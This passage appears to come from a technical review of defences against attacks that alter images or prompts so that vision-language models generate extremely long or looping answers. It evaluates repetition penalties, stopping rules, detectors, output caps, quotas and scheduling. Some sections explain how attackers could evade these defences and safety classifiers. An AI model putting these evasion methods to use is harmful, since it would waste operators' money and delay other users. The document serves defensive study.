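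JPPO's prompt is much longer, so prompt cleaning has more text to clean. Cleaning cut resource use by 17 per cent on MiniGPT-4 and 10 per cent on Qwen2.5-VL, but had almost no effect on BLIP-2, where the prompt contributes most to the attack. JPPO favours phrases with new words, which probably leaves few exact repetitions to remove.

Image transformations remove detail from ordinary users' pictures, which matters most for small print and distant objects. There is little evidence on the size of this loss. As a control, the ChronoPatch researchers applied JPEG compression to clean pictures, possibly to only 5 per cent of each picture's area. Average answer length changed by −6 to +12 per cent, depending on the model and photo collection, but length does not show whether the answers were still correct.

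### Penalising repeated tokens

A repetition penalty makes the model less likely to pick tokens that it has already used. Before each step, the software takes the raw score s of every such token and replaces it with

s / r if s is positive, or s · r if s is negative

where r is slightly above 1. With r = 1.2, a score of 20 falls to 16.7. The token then loses to any unused token that was within 3.3 points of it, which means any token at least 1/28 as probable.

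This was the most effective defence against ChronoPatch. In a test on 100 pairs of clean and attacked pictures per model, a penalty of 1.2 shortened the average answer to an attacked picture by 45 per cent on Qwen3-VL and 66 per cent on InternVL3. If the undefended answers were as long as in the main tests, the penalty cut them to about 512 and 345 tokens, compared with 403 and 244 for clean pictures, and so removed more than three-quarters of the text added by the attack.

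However, it also altered 94 of the 100 clean answers on Qwen3-VL and 51 on InternVL3. Every text repeats words such as "the", and with greedy decoding a single different word can change everything after it. The average length of clean answers fell by only 4 per cent on Qwen3-VL and rose by only 7 per cent on InternVL3. *ChronoPatch* does not report whether the altered answers were worse.

The same kind of penalty failed against LingoLoop. Fu and colleagues tested several settings on Qwen2.5-VL-3B, with 100 MS-COCO photographs and a cap of 1,024 tokens. In the last row, they also prevented the model from repeating any pair of consecutive tokens.

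| Setting | Clean | Verbose Images | LingoLoop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty 1.05 (default) | 68 | 328 | 1,024 |
| Penalty 1.10 | 66 | 265 | 1,024 |
| Penalty 1.15 | 81 | 445 | 1,024 |
| Penalty 1.05, no repeated pairs | 207 | 1,024 | 1,024 |

Every LingoLoop answer still reached the cap under the ban on repeated pairs. The ban also pushed the Verbose Images answers to the cap and made ordinary answers three times as long. Fu and colleagues suggest that answers grew longer because the model had to use new phrasings to avoid the forbidden pairs.

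The prompt template is another possible explanation. Qwen2.5-VL's template ends the operator's message with a full stop followed by EOS, the same special token that ends an answer. If the software also counts tokens in the prompt, that pair has already occurred, so the model would not be allowed to end its answer directly after a full stop. In that case, the ordinary penalty would also lower the EOS token's score, which would explain why clean answers got longer with a penalty of 1.15. An operator could avoid the problem by exempting the EOS token from both rules.

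An ordinary repetition penalty also stays the same whether a token has appeared once or 500 times, while the repeated token's lead over other tokens grows during a RECITE loop. If the penalty doesn't stop the loop early, it is therefore unlikely to stop it later.

Gao and colleagues therefore tried a penalty that grows with the number of repetitions. It counts how often each sequence of k tokens occurs in a window of recent text, then changes the scores of the tokens in the most frequent sequence:

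s′ = s · (1 + α · f)

Here f is the number of times that sequence occurs and α sets the strength. As printed, the formula raises positive scores if α is positive, which would encourage repetition. The code therefore presumably treats positive scores differently.

This penalty cut the average length of RECITE's answers by more than half, and some by up to 95 per cent. On Qwen2.5-VL-3B, half of the original length would still be about 1,000 tokens, or 16 times the length of the clean answer. The average length of ordinary answers fell by 3 per cent on that model and 4 per cent on LLaVA-7B, and did not change on InstructBLIP-7B. Gao and colleagues nevertheless warn that a strong penalty can harm legitimate answers such as tables, computer code and lists, which often need to repeat the same sequence.

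### Stopping when the text repeats

The software can end the answer when it detects a loop, instead of steering the model away from repetition. This affects an ordinary answer only if the answer triggers the rule. The version in *ChronoPatch* applies a 30 per cent threshold to the share of repeated four-token sequences in the latest 128 tokens.

On Qwen3-VL, this rule ended 29 of the 100 attacked answers early and cut the average length by 27 per cent. On InternVL3, it ended 26 early and cut the average by 36 per cent. The InternVL3 figures are hard to reconcile with the main test, where undefended answers averaged 1,022 tokens. Answers were capped at 1,024 tokens, so ending 26 early could save at most 26,624 tokens. That is 36 per cent of the total only if the undefended answers averaged less than 740 tokens.

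It is also surprising that the rule caught so few InternVL3 answers, since 66 per cent of all four-word sequences in the main test's attacked answers were repeats. One possible reason is that the loops were longer than the rule's 128-token window. If a model repeats a passage of 150 different tokens until it reaches the cap, about 85 per cent of the four-token sequences in the whole answer are repeats, but no 128-token window contains any repetition. A longer window would catch such loops, but each loop would run for longer first.

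Ni and colleagues tested EarlyStop, a rule that calculates the share of distinct words in the whole answer so far and checks for phrases of up to four words repeated several times in a row. Its thresholds are 0.55 for the share of repeated words and 0.20 for the share of distinct words. The two shares always add up to 1, so only one threshold can make a difference.

Suppose an answer starts with 80 words, 60 of them different, and then repeats a 15-word sentence made of words it has already used. The repeated sentence is too long for the phrase check to catch. The share of different words falls to 0.45, which corresponds to the first threshold, when the answer reaches about 133 words, and to 0.20 only at 300. A check on the whole answer reacts slowly because the normal opening keeps the share high.

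EarlyStop reduced the extra resource use caused by Verbose Images by 10.8 per cent on average, by LingoLoop by 5.7 per cent and by JPPO by 3.7 per cent. The small reduction for LingoLoop is unexpected because the attack is designed to cause loops, but long repeated passages could explain it. For JPPO, answer length and response time each fell by less than 3 per cent. Estimated energy fell by more, 5.8 per cent, probably because of differences in the power readings.

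JPPO avoids such rules because its answers mostly rephrase earlier content instead of looping, so the proportion of distinct words stays fairly high and few phrases recur in sequence. Ordinary detailed descriptions score similarly on both measures, so a rule strict enough to stop most JPPO answers would also cut off many legitimate ones, unless it could detect whether a sentence adds anything new.

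Hidden Tail makes the model repeat a single special token that is invisible in the displayed text, so a filter that checks only that text would miss the attack. A rule that checks the model's raw output should detect the repetition within a few dozen tokens.

The operator could also forbid special tokens that have no place in an answer, such as the one that opens a turn, without affecting ordinary users. However, *Hidden Tail* shows that an attack can also use tokens for marking objects in a picture, which a model needs when a user asks where something is.

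### Detectors that look for harmful content

Text-prompt filters have little to detect when the attack is in the image. Gao and colleagues measured perplexity, which is high when a language model assigns a text low probability. Text prompts optimised to cause long answers scored 5,104 and 17,212 on two language models, against about 200 for ordinary requests. The prompts used with RECITE images scored only 43 and 40, because they were normal questions. A language model asked to judge whether these prompts were attacks also failed to flag them.

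JPPO alters the prompt, but its text is harmless. Ni and colleagues used WildGuard, a model that screens requests for harmful content, to check 2,000 JPPO prompts built for Qwen2.5-VL and 2,000 built for BLIP-2. It rejected 1.2 per cent of the Qwen2.5-VL prompts, 0.3 per cent of the BLIP-2 prompts and none of the clean prompts. The check made ordinary requests take 24 per cent longer on Qwen2.5-VL and 21 per cent longer on BLIP-2, even when it ran on its own GPU.

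Safety models that also take the image as input did no better. Fu and colleagues gave 50 LingoLoop examples to Llama Guard 3 Vision and two versions of GuardReasoner-VL, and all three models classified every example as safe or harmless. Their developers built them to detect content such as violence and hate speech, which a very long description of a teddy bear does not contain.

In another test, Fu and colleagues gave 50 looping answers to GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro and asked what had caused them. Every response from both models gave an internal fault as the cause, even when the input included the attacked image. This is a weak test of detection, because the question already described the answers as highly unusual and repetitive. An operator could stop such an answer without knowing its cause, although the cause would matter when deciding whether to block the sender.

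### Detectors that look for long answers

Since LingoLoop shrinks the model's hidden states, Fu and colleagues tried to detect it by their size. They calculated the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the average hidden-state length for clean pictures, and flagged an answer if its value fell below

μ − N · σ

A higher N makes the detector less sensitive. The test used 50 clean and 50 attacked pictures.

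| N | Attacks detected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88% | 58% |
| 1 | 76% | 36% |
| 2 | 56% | 12% |
| 3 | 38% | 4% |

Even a 4 per cent false-alarm rate is high for a busy service. If 100 of 10,000 requests were attacks, the last setting would catch 38 of them but also flag 396 ordinary requests. That might be acceptable if a flag only led to a lower output cap, but not if it blocked the answer.

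The loss that shrinks the hidden states added only slightly to the effect of LingoLoop's EOS loss, so an attacker could probably leave it out and evade this detector without weakening the attack much. The detector would probably also miss Verbose Images, because that attack favours hidden states with larger norms.

Fu and colleagues also tested a filter that flags a finished answer if any sequence of n words occurs more than five times. It caught 68 per cent of 50 LingoLoop answers with n = 3, 56 per cent with n = 4 and 36 per cent with n = 7. They conclude that no single n works against every attack. But the shortest setting always catches at least as many attacks as the others, because any answer that repeats a seven-word sequence also repeats the three-word sequences inside it. It is likely to raise more false alarms too, though they do not report false-alarm rates.

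Because the filter runs after the model has finished, it saves no computation on that answer, though it could help the operator recognise the image or the sender next time. Running the same check during decoding would save some computation, but the loop would have to appear six times before the filter reacted, which takes more than 500 tokens for a 100-token loop.

Operators could also monitor the probability of EOS. It normally rises after punctuation, so a value that stays close to zero after many full stops might indicate an attack. However, an ordinary long answer would look similar for most of its length, because stopping earlier would leave it incomplete.

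### Training the model to stop

All the defences above leave the model's weights unchanged. In adversarial training, which Mądry and colleagues studied in image classifiers, the developer instead trains the model on attacked pictures together with the correct answers:

minimise over θ: average of [ max over δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here θ is the model's weights, x is a clean image, δ is a change within the perturbation budget and y is the correct answer. The inner step searches for the most damaging change, and the outer step adjusts the weights to withstand it. For a VLM, y would include the EOS token, so the model would learn to stop at the normal point despite the altered pixels.

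The main obstacle is the compute that the inner step requires. RECITE needs 15 seconds per picture on Qwen2.5-VL-3B, so attacking 100,000 training pictures once would take about 420 GPU-hours. Verbose Images needs 4,814 seconds per picture on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which would raise the total to more than 130,000 GPU-hours. The developer would also have to rebuild the pictures as the weights changed. Using far fewer optimisation steps would reduce the compute, but the model might then learn to resist only weak attacks.

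Training against repetition, which researchers have tried on text models, would take less work because it needs no adversarial images. If it made a VLM's loops less stable, it should weaken RECITE and LingoLoop, but it would probably do less against JPPO.

### Attackers who know the defence

None of the results above shows what happens when an attacker designs an image to withstand the defence. The ChronoPatch researchers finalised their attack images before testing the decoding rules, and Ni and colleagues compared each attack with and without a defence. Fu and colleagues do not describe rebuilding their images to evade any of the defences they tried.

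An attacker with the model's weights could include an image transformation in the optimisation. If the operator resizes pictures at random, for example, the attacker can minimise the average loss over many random resizings:

L′ = average over T of L(T(x′))

where T is one random transformation and x′ is the altered picture. Blurring and resizing let gradients through. Rounding does not, but an attacker can ignore the rounding when computing the gradient and apply it everywhere else. The resulting image would have to work under more conditions, which might make the attack weaker or the changes more visible.

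Attacks such as LingoLoop have the model write a full answer at every step of the optimisation, so the attacker can also account for a repetition penalty simply by switching it on during those steps. Defences that depend on a secret setting, such as the window length of a stopping rule, would be harder to copy exactly.

ChronoPatch can adapt to these defences without modification. If a service compresses images or penalises repetition, the search keeps the patches that still lengthen answers, as it did on three commercial services under whatever processing they apply. The 45 and 66 per cent cuts from the repetition penalty are therefore probably larger than an operator would see against an attacker who searched with the penalty already in place.

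## Limits set by the service

An operator can limit how much any request or user consumes without first recognising an attack. Gu and colleagues contrast such limits with detectors, which attackers can learn to evade. ReasoningBomb's prompts, for example, got past three detectors more than 98 per cent of the time. A limit applies whether or not a request looks like an attack, so it also affects ordinary users who need long answers or send several requests at once.

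### What an output cap leaves an attacker

The table assumes a normal answer of 80 tokens, about the length of Qwen2.5-VL-7B's description of a photograph. It shows the most one request could use under three output caps, as a multiple of a normal request. The response times are based on Zhan and colleagues' laptop measurements of Gemma-3-4B. Cache use is the memory an answer occupies multiplied by how long it occupies it, after 300 input tokens. The last column gives the share of hostile requests that would overload a server already 80 per cent busy with ordinary requests, assuming load grows in proportion to output.

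| Output cap | Length | Response time | Cache use | Hostile share that overloads the server |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 6.4 times | 5.2 times | 10 times | 3.8% |
| 1,024 | 12.8 times | 10 times | 30 times | 1.9% |
| 8,192 | 102 times | 81 times | 1,300 times | 0.24% |

Lowering the cap from 8,192 to 1,024 tokens cuts the longest possible answer to an eighth of its length. It cuts that answer's cache use to about 2 per cent of its former level, because a shorter answer needs less memory and releases it sooner. A low cap is therefore most useful on a server that is short of memory.

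These are upper limits, and a cap has no effect on an attack that never reaches it. ChronoPatch lengthened GPT-5's answers by 82 per cent, which would turn 80 tokens into 146, well below all three caps. By contrast, LingoLoop, from Fu and colleagues, pushed every answer from Qwen2.5-VL-3B to the cap, whether that was 256 tokens or 2,048, so the operator's setting determined how much extra computation the attack caused. In Ni and colleagues' tests of JPPO on BLIP-2, lowering the cap from 512 tokens to 128 reduced response time from 47 times the clean value to 10 times. Both groups varied the cap to study their attacks, not to evaluate a defence, but their results are direct evidence that caps work against altered images.

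Commercial models allow far longer answers. Gemini 3.0 Pro had a limit of about 65,000 output tokens as of April 2026, according to Google documentation cited in Wang and colleagues' study of shared servers. At that limit, an 80-token answer could grow about 800-fold. Developers can often set a lower cap with each request, but this is optional on some services, and Ni and colleagues did not set one when they tested Qwen2.5-VL-72B. In the earlier marketplace example, where a description takes 200 tokens, a cap of 300 would reduce the extra daily cost of 1,000 looping photographs from $37.50 to 15 cents.

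### Ordinary answers that a low cap cuts off

Some models normally write far more than 80 tokens. Qwen3-VL-8B averaged 403 on clean photographs in the ChronoPatch tests, so a cap of 512 would probably cut off many of its ordinary descriptions. In the Hidden Tail tests, 3 per cent of MiMo-VL-7B's answers to clean pictures reached a cap of 2,048 tokens.

A low cap does more harm when a model writes out its reasoning, because a model that reaches the cap while still reasoning returns no answer. Gu and colleagues cite *CoT-Valve*, in which a model's reasoning on school mathematics problems averaged 741 tokens. A cap of 512 would cut off reasoning of that length. Gu and colleagues warn that truncation most affects difficult but legitimate questions, since the operator has to set the cap without knowing how hard the next question will be.

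Operators can also encourage shorter answers. *CoT-Valve* adjusted the model's weights and reduced average reasoning length from 741 to 225 tokens, with an accuracy loss of less than 0.2 per cent. Instructing a model to reason concisely shortened responses by about 48 per cent. Neither method guarantees a maximum length. A model can ignore an instruction to be brief, and nobody has shown that the adjusted weights still keep answers short under attack. But if ordinary reasoning is shorter, the operator can set a much lower hard cap without cutting off ordinary answers.

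The cap can also vary with the task. A service that writes captions needs far fewer tokens than one that transcribes documents. A chatbot could stop at 512 tokens and let the user ask for more, counting each continuation as another request towards the user's limit.

A cap on response length may not harm a user who unknowingly uploads an attack image. Under the Hidden Tail attack, Qwen2.5-VL's visible answers averaged 160 tokens and came before the invisible tail, so a 512-token cap would usually cut off only part of the tail.

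### Limits on work and limits on results

A cap saves computation only if it takes effect before the compute-intensive stage. Gu and colleagues distinguish admission caps, which limit what enters such a stage, from emission caps, which limit the results that leave it.

An object detector proposes many overlapping boxes, and a step called non-maximum suppression compares them and discards duplicates. In common implementations, the time this takes grows roughly with the square of the number of boxes. Gu and colleagues describe a test in which lowering the maximum number of reported objects from 300 to 10 reduced the output of four latency attacks from between 152 and 300 boxes to between 6 and 8. This limit reduced the work of later stages, but the software applied it after comparing all the boxes, so it may have saved no time in non-maximum suppression.

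TrackShield, a defence for object trackers, limits how many objects the tracker tries to match between frames. It applies this cap before the matching, which is the slow step, and the cap alone cut tracking time under attack from 140 to 13 milliseconds. In a different tracker, an earlier step that was not capped still took 10.85 of the total 10.94 seconds.

A VLM takes one decoding step per output token, so an output cap limits computation as well as response length, but only if the software stops the model at the cap. Shortening the text after the model finishes saves no computation. A cap that counts only visible tokens would be almost as ineffective against Hidden Tail, because most of the output it induces is invisible.

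An output cap does not limit prefill, which needs separate limits on image size and prompt length. Those limits would do little against the attacks described here, because an altered image is the same size as the original and JPPO remains nearly as effective with short prompts.

Capping each call separately also does not limit the total output for a task. An AI agent that calls a model 50 times for one task can generate 25,600 tokens without exceeding a cap of 512 tokens per call. Gu and colleagues conclude that a service needs to keep a total across all stages as well.

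### Request limits in the JPPO gateway tests

Ni and colleagues tested several controls on a gateway, the software that receives requests before they reach the model, in front of the four-GPU setup from their overload tests. Each request used one permit, and each user could hold up to two permits, with five added per minute. Ordinary users sent at most one request a minute on average. A single attacker sent 2.2 a minute to Qwen2.5-VL or 3.5 to BLIP-2, enough to push the system just past its capacity.

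The researchers replayed the same traffic under each policy. The table gives results for MS-COCO. Load is the work admitted relative to capacity, and delay is ordinary users' 95th-percentile response time relative to that of the same gateway without an attack.

| Policy | Qwen2.5-VL: attacks admitted | Load | Delay | BLIP-2: attacks admitted | Load | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No controls | 100% | 1.04 | 43 times | 100% | 1.10 | 109 times |
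| Request limit | 91% | 1.01 | 13 times | 83% | 1.04 | 81 times |
| Request limit and content filter | 90% | 1.00 | 15 times | 83% | 1.03 | 86 times |
| Request limit and early stopping | 91% | 1.00 | 12 times | 83% | 1.01 | 73 times |

On Qwen2.5-VL, the request limit rejected only 9 per cent of the attacks but cut the delay by more than two-thirds. The system was only 4 per cent over capacity, so a small reduction in work removed most of the excess. The same limit would have helped much less against a heavier attack. With the limit in place, ordinary users still faced delays 13 times longer than normal on Qwen2.5-VL and 81 times longer on BLIP-2.

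Early stopping, which ends repetitive answers, reduced the delay a little further. The WildGuard content filter rejects only 1.2 per cent of JPPO's prompts for Qwen2.5-VL and 0.3 per cent for BLIP-2, and adding it slightly increased the delay. Ordinary requests may have had to wait while the filter processed JPPO's longer prompts, but the increase could also be due to chance.

The attacker's average rate was below the limit of five a minute, so the gateway rejected only random bursts. If requests arrive at random, a standard queueing calculation gives the rejected share as

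1 − 1 / (r + e^(−r))

where r is the number of requests per minute divided by the number of new permits per minute. The result is within about one percentage point of the measured rejections in all four combinations of model and dataset. The same formula shows what a stricter limit would do on Qwen2.5-VL. Ordinary users in this calculation send one request a minute.

| New permits per minute | Attacker's requests rejected | Ordinary requests rejected |
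|---|---|---|
| 5 | 8% | 2% |
| 2 | 30% | 10% |
| 1 | 57% | 27% |

A request limit strict enough to block most of this attack would therefore also reject more than a quarter of ordinary requests. The attacker differs from other users mainly in the length of the answers, which a request limit does not measure.

### Counting tokens instead of requests

A quota on output tokens would account for that difference. The attacker on Qwen2.5-VL used about 1,100 output tokens a minute, and an ordinary user about 80. A quota of 400 tokens a minute would leave the ordinary user the same fivefold margin as the request limit, but allow only about 37 per cent of the attacker's output. The load would fall from 1.04 to about 0.89, which is below capacity. Ni and colleagues did not test such a quota.

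A service that enforces a token quota doesn't know how long an answer will be when it admits the request. It can reserve the full output cap in advance, which penalises users whose answers are short, or subtract the tokens afterwards, which lets at least one long answer through. The service also has to count tokens that the interface hides.

Both kinds of limit fail if one person controls many accounts. The attacker in this example could stay under the token quota by using three accounts. Wang and colleagues suggest a quota on the KV cache memory each customer can use across all their accounts. If the quota is low enough, no single customer can fill the cache.

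A limit on total requests from all unverified users works however many accounts there are, but it also blocks legitimate requests. Gu and colleagues describe a test of such a limit against GateDrain, the attack that makes local devices send more work to a shared cloud model. The limit cut the 99th percentile of ordinary users' response times from about 1.7 seconds to 85 milliseconds, but the service refused 52.1 per cent of legitimate requests from unverified users, up from 2.8 per cent. Local devices had to handle the refused requests themselves, and overall accuracy for ordinary users fell from 89.7 to 85.5 per cent.

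### Charging by the token

Token prices discourage attackers who want to waste computation, but may be too low to discourage those who want to cause delays. The two-hour overload on Qwen2.5-VL took about 275 hostile requests, which would cost 21 cents at 511 tokens each and $1.50 per million output tokens. If each GPU handled 16 requests at once, the attacker might need up to 16 times as many, at a cost of about $3.40. Attacking a service with thousands of GPUs would cost a substantial amount, but charging the attacker would still not shorten other users' waits.

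Pay-per-use pricing protects the provider better than it protects customers. OWASP, a community that publishes widely used lists of software security risks, calls attacks that exploit this pricing "denial of wallet". The marketplace in the earlier example would be a victim of such an attack. An output cap limits its loss per image. A spending limit would cap the total loss, but reaching that limit would stop the service for everyone.

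### Time limits and queues

A time limit ends a request after a fixed number of seconds. JPPO raised Qwen2.5-VL's average response time from 4.6 to 24 seconds. With a limit of 10 seconds, each hostile request would take at most 2.2 times the normal time, and the share of hostile requests needed to overload a server that is already 80 per cent busy would rise from about 4.6 to 10 per cent. The clock should start when the model begins work, because if it included time in the queue, an overloaded service would cancel ordinary requests that had merely waited too long. The limit also has to stop the model itself, because no computation is saved if the gateway ends the request while the GPU keeps generating.

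An output cap is more predictable than a time limit because 512 tokens is the same amount of text on any machine, while response time depends on the hardware and on how many other requests are running.

Scheduling can reduce the harm to other users without cutting any answer short. With skip-ahead admission, a small request may start before a larger one that is waiting for memory. Fair queuing shares the server's capacity among users, so someone who has already used a lot has to wait. Wang and colleagues expect these methods to remove most of the blocking they observed on vLLM, but did not test them. They note that strict fairness could starve legitimate users with long inputs. Answers already in progress would also keep their memory and continue to slow the generation of other users' answers.

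Some systems estimate how many tokens a request will need and send short and long requests to separate groups of GPUs. An altered image could mislead this estimate because the request looks like an ordinary photograph with a short question. The operator could instead move an answer to the group for long requests once it passes a certain length. This would require no prediction, although moving the answer's cache would take some time.

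Extra hardware also helps. When Wang and colleagues spread a model over four GPUs instead of two, their attack caused much shorter waits. With eight, it no longer had a serious effect because the attacker could not fill the larger cache.

### Answers from a cache

If the same picture and prompt arrive again, a service can return the stored answer without running the model. Reusing only the KV cache of the repeated input would save at most the prefill computation, because the model would still have to generate the long answer.

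Ni and colleagues calculated what share of attack requests a server would have to answer from a cache of stored answers to avoid overload. The share was 35 to 50 per cent for Qwen2.5-VL and 65 to 85 per cent for BLIP-2, depending on the dataset. It also depends on how many requests are hostile. By the load formula used earlier, a server running Qwen2.5-VL at 80 per cent load would need to answer about 9 per cent of attack requests from the cache if they made up 5 per cent of the traffic, but 81 per cent if they made up 20 per cent.

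An attacker who sends the same image repeatedly would easily exceed these rates. Slightly altered copies would not match the cached image but would probably keep most of their effect, since light JPEG compression reduced JPPO's resource use by only 1.5 per cent. A cache that accepted near matches could catch them, but it might also give a user the answer to someone else's similar photograph. Building a new attack for each request would also avoid the cache, but it would take nearly an hour of GPU time per input on Qwen2.5-VL.

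### Current guidance and what researchers have tested

OWASP's *LLM10:2025 Unbounded Consumption* lists fifteen measures against excessive use of language models. They include input size checks, per-user quotas, time limits, restrictions on queued work, and reducing service under heavy load to avoid complete failure. None of the fifteen explicitly names an output cap, although an operator could treat one as part of managing resources. The entry also advises restricting access to token probabilities. That would deprive VLMInferSlow of the scores it relies on, but would not affect ChronoPatch, which needs only the finished answer.

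OWASP (2026) published a new edition of its list in September, drawing on thousands of real incidents and expert opinion. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*, unbounded consumption rose from tenth place to sixth, which OWASP attributed to the resources and costs involved in tackling it. The category covers every kind of excessive use, so its higher rank is not evidence of attacks with altered images. NIST's 2025 taxonomy classifies energy-latency attacks as attacks on availability but contains no guidance for operators on choosing a cap or request rate.

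The evidence for these controls against altered images is narrow. Several groups have varied the output cap for single requests. Ni and colleagues tested early stopping against four attacks, including Verbose Images and LingoLoop. They tested request limits and the content filter only against JPPO, and used a single attacker account in the gateway tests. They calculated their figures for caching rather than measuring them, and did not test time limits or production scheduling. Wang and colleagues discussed memory quotas and fair queuing, but only for text models. Zhang and colleagues found in their survey of resource consumption that most methods for shortening answers aim to save money in normal use, and that defences designed to stop runaway output in multimodal models are largely absent.
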